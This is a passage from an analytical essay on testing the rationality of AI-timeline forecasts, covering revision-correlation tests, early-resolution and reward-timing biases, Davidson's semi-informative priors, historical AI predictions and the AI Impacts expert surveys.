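The under-reacting forecaster from the previous section should have gone straight from 40 to 60 percent. If they instead close half the remaining gap at each update, they go to 50, then 55, then 57.5, so the revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 points. Each revision is half the one before, so b is 0.5. Fresh news would add random changes, but over a long record the estimate of b would still be near 0.5.

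Nordhaus examined macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of his 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They concluded that forecasters responded to shocks slowly, as they would if they disliked large, rapid changes that would make them look inconsistent.

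Augenblick and Rabin found the opposite among their volunteers. The economists and the volunteers differed in many ways, including the subjects they forecast and what they stood to lose by changing their minds in public. A prominent AI forecaster may have a reputation to protect, as the economists did, but may also follow daily news, as the volunteers did. So we can't safely infer from either result which error to expect in AI timelines.

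A related test uses the final errors instead of the next revisions. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on UK inflation, tested whether errors were uncorrelated with past revisions. If forecasts that have just been raised usually still turn out too low, the forecasters should have raised them further. This test needs outcomes, which are published regularly for inflation. The Bank's data covered seven events with about 23 monthly forecasts each. AGI forecasts have no outcome yet, so they can only be tested by comparing revisions with each other.

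Averages of many people's forecasts can fail Nordhaus's test even if every individual passes. For example, half the users of a forecasting platform might read an important report in March and the other half in April, with each user raising their forecast once, by the right amount. The platform's average would rise in March and again in April, so its revisions would be positively correlated even though nobody under-reacted. A slow-moving community forecast is therefore weak evidence that individual forecasters under-react.

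The usual statistical tests can also find bias where there is none. Standard correlation tests assume that the variability of forecasts stays constant, but forecasts near 50 percent can move much more than those near 0 or 100. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 series from perfectly rational forecasters, the simple correlation test wrongly found bias 67 percent of the time. Versions that allow for changing variability avoided this problem in most of their simulations, but they seldom detected real bias.

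In one simulation, each forecaster gave new evidence only 85 percent of its proper weight. With 100 complete series, the movement test detected this bias 63 percent of the time, the robust correlation test 14 percent, and a test of whether the average revision was zero 8 percent. With ten series, the movement test detected it 13 percent of the time. However, these simulated forecasters never made up for the evidence they discounted, whereas the forecaster who closes half the gap each time eventually catches up. Nordhaus's test is better suited to detecting this gradual catching up, which is what people usually mean when they accuse AI forecasters of moving too slowly.

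Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggested pooling revisions across events to gain statistical power when each event has only a few forecasts. Pooling helps most when the events are distinct. A forecaster's dates for automated coding and for AGI usually move together after the same news, so pooling them adds much less power than a second independent record would.

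### Counting directions

The easiest approach uses only the direction of each revision. The runs test counts unbroken stretches of revisions in the same direction and compares the count with what a random order would produce. With u upward revisions and d downward ones, the expected number of runs is

1 + 2ud / (u + d)

Suppose a forecaster moves their date later five times and then earlier five times. That makes two runs, or unbroken series of moves in the same direction. If the same ten moves came in random order, they would average six runs, and the chance of only two would be 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent. This suggests that revisions cluster, as they would if the forecaster reacted slowly to each change in the evidence or followed the prevailing mood. The same pattern could arise by chance even if each month's news was hard to predict from the last, with months of good news followed by months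 of bad news, but so clean a split would be unusual.

The runs test takes the numbers of upward and downward revisions as given, so it can't detect the pattern people complain about most, a lopsided split between the two directions. If all ten revisions go the same way, they form one run whatever their order. Detecting a lopsided split requires a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would land at least that unevenly. Five revisions would all go the same way by chance 6 percent of the time (2 in 32), which just misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

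A less extreme tendency takes much longer to detect. Suppose a forecaster really does revise earlier 70 percent of the time, and we want an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the 5 percent level. The normal approximation gives the number of revisions needed:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

With quarterly updates, 47 revisions take nearly twelve years. Detecting an 80 to 20 split would take about 20 revisions, or five years, and detecting a 60 to 40 split would take about 194, or 48 years. Two years of quarterly updates give only eight revisions, which must all go the same way to be significant at the 5 percent level. A forecaster who revises in one direction 70 percent of the time would make all eight revisions in that direction about 6 percent of the time.

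The revisions must also be independent. If ten forecasters follow the same news and their revisions have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent forecasters.

Even a record long enough to establish the 70/30 split wouldn't establish bias, because unbiased revisions can produce the same split if the falls are larger than the rises. Testing whether the average revision is zero avoids this problem, but occasional large falls make the average noisy. Suppose an unbiased forecaster has a 70 percent chance of raising the forecast by three points each quarter and a 30 percent chance of lowering it by seven. If a biased forecaster's revisions were all one point higher, the test would need about 165 revisions, or 41 years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

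### Early arrivals and early rewards

These tests assume that the record is a fair sample of what forecasters said and what happened, which is often untrue for events without a scheduled date. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10 percent. Anyone who scores only the earthquakes that have happened will conclude that the forecasts were too low. The areas that haven't had a large earthquake can't yet be counted as evidence that the forecasts were too high, because the forecast period runs until 2038.

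Suppose 100 independent questions about AI milestones each have a true 30 percent chance of a "yes" within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, about six will have resolved, all of them "yes", and the rest will still be open. Someone who studies only the resolved questions will find that every milestone forecast at 30 percent was reached.

Lehmann measured this bias on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date, and all 35 had resolved early because the event had happened. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which made forecasters look more sceptical than they were. Leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known, avoids this bias.

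The bias affects revisions too. Suppose the earlier forecaster, who gives AGI a constant yearly chance and a 50 percent chance within five years, makes the same forecast for 100 different milestones. After a year, about 13 should have arrived, raising those forecasts by 50 points, while the other 87 forecasts fall by 7.4 points each. The average change is zero, but someone who looks only at the resolved questions will find only upward revisions. The record for AGI itself is missing the upward jump, because AGI hasn't arrived yet.

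Forecasts that spread probability across individual years largely avoid the problem. If a forecaster gives a probability for the period before the end of 2026, that part can be scored when the year ends, whatever the final deadline.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe how the timing of rewards can distort forecasts. When a question asks whether something will happen before 2030, a "yes" can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. If the platform awards points or prestige as soon as the answer is known, impatient forecasters therefore have a reason to overstate the chance of a "yes".

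In their simplest case there are two periods, and a forecaster values a reward in the earlier one 1 + r times as much as the same reward in the later one. If the true probability is p, of which p₁ falls in the earlier period, the report that gives the best expected Brier score, after weighting for impatience, is

report = (p + p₁r) / (1 + p₁r)

If the true chance is 40 percent, half of it early, and r = 0.25, the best report is about 43 percent. When forecasters give a whole distribution of dates, Hoga and Lehmann prove that impatience shifts the reported distribution earlier. For example, if an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years and the forecaster discounts rewards by 5 percent a year, the reported median is 7.6 years away instead of 10.

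To see whether real forecasters do this, they compared 775 Metaculus questions with a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. They used only questions that had to be settled by August 2024, so Lehmann's early-arrival bias didn't apply. When forecasters said 25 percent, the event happened 23.2 percent of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1 percent of the time on those that could resolve early. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same person and balanced the topics. Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could resolve early, against 0.0023 on fixed-date questions. Removing this difference would have improved accuracy on the questions that could resolve early by more than 3.5 percent.

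The overestimation is well supported, but impatience may not be the whole cause. Half of the forecasts covered at most 118 days. On questions where the event happened 70 percent of the time, the fitted forecast was 79 percent. For impatience alone to explain that, forecasters would have to value rewards for a "yes" about 60 percent more than rewards for a "no", which is very steep discounting over a few months. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their data can't fully separate preferences from a cognitive bias, but they reply that the error reversed on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. That counts against a general habit of saying "yes", but people who overestimate how soon things will change would make the same reversed error.

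Whatever its cause, such an overestimate produces lopsided revisions. If forecasters say 36 percent when the true chance is 30, their forecasts must fall by six points on average before the question resolves, and their dates will slip later by more than the passage of time justifies. Platforms could reduce the incentive by asking about a fixed date and paying everyone on that date, which Hoga and Lehmann think is the best option in most areas. This would do less for public figures, because someone who predicts an early breakthrough gets the credit as soon as it happens, even if no platform scores the forecast.

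### Commitments made before the news

All the tests so far try to infer from a record of revisions how a forecaster responds to evidence. It is more direct to have the forecaster say in advance how strong each possible piece of evidence would be. Let H be AGI by the end of 2030, to which the forecaster gives 30 percent, and let E be the next leading model doubling the previous time-horizon record. They write down that E has an 80 percent chance if H is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. Bayes' rule then fixes both revisions:

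P(H | E) = 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%

P(H | not E) = 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 15%

If the model doubles the record and the forecaster goes to 45 percent, they have moved further than they said they would. If it doesn't and they go only to 25 percent, they have hardly responded.

These responses are easiest to compare in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because evidence of a given strength moves log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. The score for each result is the actual change in log-odds divided by the promised change, so a forecaster who revises exactly as promised scores 1. In this example the score is about 1.4 for the good result and 0.3 for the bad one. Only one of the two results can happen, so the comparison requires many such commitments across different results. But it can be made before any AGI forecast resolves, and skew doesn't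 distort it, because the commitment already allows for a large fall after a rare disappointment.

Forecasters who commit in advance to how they will revise can still evade the test. They may choose likelihoods that treat good news as strong evidence and bad news as weak evidence, then follow them faithfully. Other news may also arrive at the same time and give them a legitimate reason to depart from the plan. The best results to commit to are therefore specific and near-term, with an agreed way of deciding whether they have occurred. Forecasters should also record the new forecast soon after each result.

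A platform can collect the same commitment through conditional forecasts. It asks each person for the chance of AGI by 2030 if a named result occurs and the chance if it doesn't. Once the outcome is known, it compares the answer for that outcome with the person's ordinary forecast at that time. The platform can also check, as soon as it has both answers, whether their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, matches the person's current forecast.

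Researchers can test for symmetry with an experiment instead of waiting for real news. They would match forecasters by their starting forecasts and randomly show one member of each pair a report that progress has sped up, and the other an otherwise identical report that it has slowed. The two reports must be equally informative, and researchers must compare the responses in log-odds. A forecast of 20 percent should rise by 13 points if the evidence doubles the odds but fall by only 9 if it halves them, so a difference in percentage points would not by itself show bias.

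If individual responses, rescaled so that both reports call for the same change, have a standard deviation of ten points, a study with about 175 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point asymmetry. That is a large study, but it could be finished in a week. It would be less realistic than observing reactions to actual news, because at least one of the reports has to be hypothetical or false, and people may respond more calmly to an exercise than to a widely discussed new model. Researchers who use false reports also have to correct them afterwards.

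### Measuring updates in language models

A language model can answer the same question with and without a piece of news, which a person can't do after reading it. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used this to build a test called EvolveCast. They paired 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news stories from around the times when forecasters posted comments, which gave 1,613 pairs. For each pair, a model gave one forecast as of the question's opening date and another after seeing the news. Yuan and colleagues then compared the direction and size of the model's change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

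The models' updates were often inconsistent and mostly too small. The best model matched the community's direction (up, down or no real change) in only about 35 percent of pairs. When the researchers asked for just the direction instead of probabilities, the best result rose to nearly 49 percent. The models could partly infer what the news implied but were poor at converting it into probabilities.

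The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The change in the community's forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, whereas a model usually saw only the latest headline and so ought to move less. Missing news can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Yuan and colleagues gave two of the larger models all the earlier headlines they had collected, those models agreed with the community less often. The models also stated their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of a few percentage points.

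All the models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger systems that people now use for forecasting. Researchers could still adapt the method to test for asymmetry by showing a model equally strong good and bad news about the same question and comparing how far its forecast moves each time. It would be better to calculate the correct update in advance than to take it from a crowd's forecasts, since human forecasters can also move too much, as the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data did.

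## Base rates from seventy years of AI predictions

A forecaster whose own record is too short to test can start from a base rate instead, and there are many past AI predictions to draw on. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018. But it is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. The outcomes of earlier AI predictions mostly show how people choose dates. A forecaster can get a probability for AGI from how long other ambitious technologies took, but that leaves out almost everything specific to AI.

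### Ninety-five predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature back to 1950.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a 50 percent date, he used that. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unadjusted because the list had about as many of one as of the other. These conversions took a lot of judgement. For example, under the midpoint rule, predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can end up 50 years apart, though they probably mean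 much the same thing, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were later than 2100. The one clear pattern was that predictors favored dates about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their career.

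There is also an innocent explanation. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed, such as one with a constant yearly chance of AGI. But this explanation weakens with each year that passes without AGI. A median of twenty years implies a yearly chance of about 3.4 percent, and at that rate the chance of no AGI between 1956 and 2026 would be only 9 percent. Someone who began with that forecast should by now have lowered the yearly chance and moved the median further away.

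Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22 percent) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted time to AI. If the claim were true for AI, older predictors would give markedly shorter times, so it is probably wrong.

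### Errors and selection in the data

The 2012 paper's most striking conclusion, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace explained the error in 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read a column as marking who was an expert, when it recorded how the predictor had arrived at the date. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

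AI Impacts sorted the predictors again by field and removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. Armstrong also did a recount and found that 54 percent of the AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. The preference for predicting AI about twenty years ahead therefore remains after the correction, but it is much stronger among people who chose to work on AGI.

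AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this selection effect probably makes published predictions too early, by on the order of decades, since most of them come from AI and AGI researchers. It also notes that expertise could explain the gap.

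People who expect AI in ten years also have more reason to publish a forecast than people who expect it in a hundred, who will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a simpler error in the original collection, which included Kurzweil's side of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out his opponent's. From a rough comparison of public statements with surveys of similar people, AI Impacts estimated that publication biases move the median prediction earlier by less than a decade.

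By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the failed predictions had about the same time horizons as the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same errors. AI Impacts showed why this doesn't follow. Suppose that every year from 1981 to 2010 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, 20 of the ten-year predictions and 10 of the twenty-year ones have failed, but none of the thirty-year ones. On average, the failed predictions have shorter horizons than the full set, even though people made the same three predictions every year. So if the real failed predictions had horizons as long as the full set, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones.

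AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had timelines of about the same length. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with timelines shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time, but six public statements are a poor guide to what the whole field believed. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the results of Donald Michie's 1973 poll of 63 people working in or around AI. One expected human-level AI in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50 years.

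### Counting years instead of predictions

All 15 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong, but zero would be a bad base rate for new predictions, because no prediction could be right until AGI arrived.

Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. On the first, experts' dates are informative, and AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the date they give. On the second, the dates are uninformative, and the chance is 10 percent. One failed forecast would lower the probability of the first view from 50 percent to 36 percent. Fifteen independent failures would lower it to less than 0.02 percent. The real dates were spread over several decades, so their failures are stronger evidence than a single failure, but they are far from independent.

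It is simpler to ignore the predictions and count years of research. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, we can treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for the field, as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. Laplace's rule starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p is

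P(AGI next year) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

With 70 failures, this is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. For the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failure in each year, and nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore about 12 percent, and the median arrival date is 2097, 71 years away. If ten more years pass without AGI, the median will be 2117, 81 years away. The median date thus moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI. One of those years is just time passing, and the other comes from the added evidence that AGI is hard to build.

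The rule's obvious flaw is that it starts with absurdly high estimates. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 percent. After 70 years the length of a trial hardly matters, since monthly trials give 12.5 percent for the next decade instead of 12.3. But the high starting point still inflates the estimate, because the calculation includes no reason to doubt that AGI will come next year except that it hasn't come already.

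### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, whose 8 percent estimate for AGI by 2036 came up earlier, tries to give Laplace's rule a more sensible starting point. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much research and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

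If the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, Davidson's preferred version of the rule gives, after n failures,

P(AGI next year) = 1/(X + n)

P(AGI within k years) = k/(X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson chose X by looking at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

- For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, he listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he suggested a first-year chance of 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading.
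- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade. This suggested a chance below 1/100.
- Only about two past developments have transformed work and society as AGI might, which suggested a chance below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year.

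Davidson considers the first class the most relevant and the conjectures the least, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more years until 2036, the best guess gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 percent, and the range gives 1.5 to 9 percent.

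The start date affects the estimate less than one might expect. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2 percent, but that count treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year now. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the ancient start date gave about 3 percent.

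The definition of a trial matters more. Besides a calendar year, Davidson considered a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities had been growing quickly. He assumed that the number of AI researchers was rising by 11 percent a year, compared with a typical 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than usual.

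| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. That produced the 8 percent, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent. The computing estimate averages two cases, in which the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million or $100 billion. The lower figure now looks far too low. Davidson reported that spending rose more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, and at that pace it would have passed $100 million by about 2023.

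The estimate depends most on the first-year chance, which is also the least certain input. With calendar-year trials, increasing it from 1/3000 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5 to 12 percent. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's explanation of the model, objected that a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning and that the whole approach is useless. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading and other technologies in the same reference classes. Davidson had partly allowed for this, since his second reference class is meant to stop the method from predicting too many inventions.

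The model also leaves out how good AI has become. With calendar-year trials, it would give the same forecast today whether AI had not improved since 2020 or had learned to write most software. Davidson meant it as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and that evidence now matters much more than the year count. With his best guess, six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

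### How other technology forecasts have done

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) asked a panel to review the list, and it judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the capability and cost of computing that were already visible in 1967.

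A hit rate below 50 percent for events called "very likely" is a sign of overconfidence that AI forecasters should take seriously. The 80 percent figure is less useful for forecasting AGI. Kahn and Wiener's correct computing forecasts were mostly about things that cheaper and faster hardware would make possible, whereas nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, or whether more computing power is enough. All 100 forecasts also came from one book, so the percentages reflect its two authors' judgment as much as the reliability of technology forecasting in general.

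### Do old failures count against new dates?

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about any AI date. Their main reason, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect, is that experts do best when they get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none. A researcher who predicts AGI in twenty years may retire before learning whether the prediction was any good. On this view, today's dates come from the same unreliable kind of judgement as the old ones and should be trusted no more.

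Defenders of newer forecasts reply that most of the old ones relied on feelings, while theirs extrapolate from measurements. This argument has some support. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found that models did better than expert judgement and that experts were overconfident. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power, investment and the performance of larger models contain information about the future.

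But some of the old forecasts used measured trends too. Armstrong and Sotala describe a category that extrapolated Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to the point where computers would match the brain. They object that such arguments work only if AGI needs no new insights, which many forecasters never showed. Forecasts built on METR's time horizon are better in one respect, because they extrapolate what AI can do and not just hardware power, but forecasters still have to guess what horizon AGI needs.

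The other defence is that most people never expected AGI by now. In Michie's poll, 46 of the 63 respondents thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, so its absence in 1993 was consistent with their forecasts. By 2023, however, the 20 people who had said 50 years were also wrong, which brought the failures to 37 out of 63. Davidson's model gives this defence more support. With a first-year chance of 1/300, there was an 81 percent chance of getting through the first 70 years without AGI, and even with 1/100 the chance was 59 percent. Seventy years without AGI is strong evidence against a confident forecast in 1956 that it would take ten years, but weak evidence against a forecast that it would probably take a century.

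The base rates also determine how strong the newer evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Moving from Laplace's 12 percent to a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years requires evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. Davidson's calendar-year rule, with a first-year chance of 1/300, gives a ten-year chance from 2026 of only 2.6 percent, so reaching 50 percent requires evidence that is 37 times as likely. Rapid progress on software tasks could be that strong if such progress rarely happens long before AGI. It would justify a much smaller increase if AI could master those tasks decades before it matched people at everything else.

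## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Unlike base rates, forecasts by people who build or follow AI can account for how capable it has become. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when machines will outperform humans at everything, and their combined date has moved earlier every time. Forecasters on Metaculus have answered similar questions since 2020, and their dates have moved both ways. Neither series follows a fixed group of people, so the dates can shift because different people responded as well as because people changed their minds.

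### Four surveys of AI researchers

The main question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A separate question is about when every occupation will be fully automatable.

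| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old at publication, so the 2042 date does not reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

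The dates in the table come from combined forecasts, not from the median respondent's answer. Some respondents give the chance of HLMI by certain years, and others give the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a smooth probability curve to each of 1,714 people's answers about HLMI, averages the curves, and reports when the average reaches 50 percent.

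Suppose three people each expect a constant yearly chance of HLMI, with medians 10, 20 and 100 years away. Their median answer is 20 years, but the average of their probability curves reaches 50 percent after about 23. The difference can be larger when many people give very distant dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives a headline figure of about 120 years for automating all occupations, while the median answer in its supplementary table is 100.

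A shift to an earlier date also looks larger when it is reported as a shorter wait, because the wait shrinks as time passes even if the date stays the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI fell eight years, from 45 to 37, but six years had passed, so the date moved only two years earlier. Portfolio reports that the wait fell 27 years over the four surveys, from 45 to 18. Eight years passed between 2016 and 2024, so the date moved 19 years earlier.

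The forecast date should also have moved later as years passed without HLMI, by six years if the chance of it arriving was the same each year. Instead it moved two years earlier, to 2059, so the two-year change understates how far other evidence, or a different sample, had shifted the forecast.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The largest change came between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, which AI Impacts noted in its summary of the 2023 results were only fourteen months apart. AI Impacts now describes the change as 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, but its original 2022 result was 2059, which would make the change 12 years.

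OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so respondents had an obvious reason to revise their forecasts. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a large revision made sense only if such systems came much sooner than respondents had expected. The survey can't show whether they did, because it didn't record what the 2023 respondents had expected a year earlier.

AI Impacts also invited a broader group in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote to around 20,000 people. If authors at the added venues expected HLMI much sooner, the combined forecast could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

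To explain the whole 13-year change, though, the differences between venues would have to be very large. Suppose the new venues supplied half of the 2023 sample and the NeurIPS and ICML authors still expected HLMI in 2060. The new half would then need a date of around 2034 to bring the combined date to 2047, which means expecting HLMI 11 years after the survey instead of 37. (This treats the combined date as a simple average, which is only roughly right.) People who publish in neighbouring journals and conferences are unlikely to disagree that much, so most of the change probably came from changed opinions in the field.

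Question wording can't easily explain the change either. Sarma and colleagues say that framing effects can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of HLMI stays the same, which is about as much as the whole change from 2022 to 2023. But AI Impacts assigns the different versions at random and has kept them nearly identical in every survey, so wording effects should mostly cancel between one of its surveys and the next. They don't cancel between an AI Impacts survey and someone else's, where a ten-year difference may come from wording alone. AI Impacts leaves a 2019 follow-up by other researchers out of its series because, it says, they altered many of the questions.

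### From 2047 to 2042

The later five-year move is harder to interpret. AI Impacts drew the 2023 and 2024 samples from the same six venues, so new venues can't explain the change. But the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, so roughly a third of the people who would have answered under the 2023 conditions may not have answered in 2024. If that third expected HLMI in 2057 and the rest expected it in 2042, losing them would be enough to move the combined date from 2047 to 2042.

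A 15-year difference between people who answer readily and people who need more persuading is large but not absurd. To try to prevent this sort of bias, AI Impacts pays respondents and sends reminders, according to its *FAQ*. It also describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people don't take part because they hold strong views about AI's dangers. The *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for invitation lists of over 20,000 was about 10 percent. A 10 percent rate is therefore normal for a survey of this size, though it leaves the opinions of nine in ten invited people unknown.

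AI Impacts' findings about who is missing from its survey are only partly reassuring. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the forecast date even earlier. Portfolio reports that the survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the six venues. Those researchers see unreleased models, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, so it isn't clear that adding them would make the forecast more accurate.

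The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, or about 2.5 percentage points a year at first and 2 a year later on. At those rates, fourteen months without HLMI should have moved the 50 percent date only about eight months later. It moved five years earlier instead, so either the respondents had become considerably more optimistic about the pace of progress, or a more optimistic group had replied.

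### Tasks and occupations

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will outperform humans differ by more than half a century depending on whether they are asked about all tasks or all occupations. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey, reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and 56 years in the next survey.

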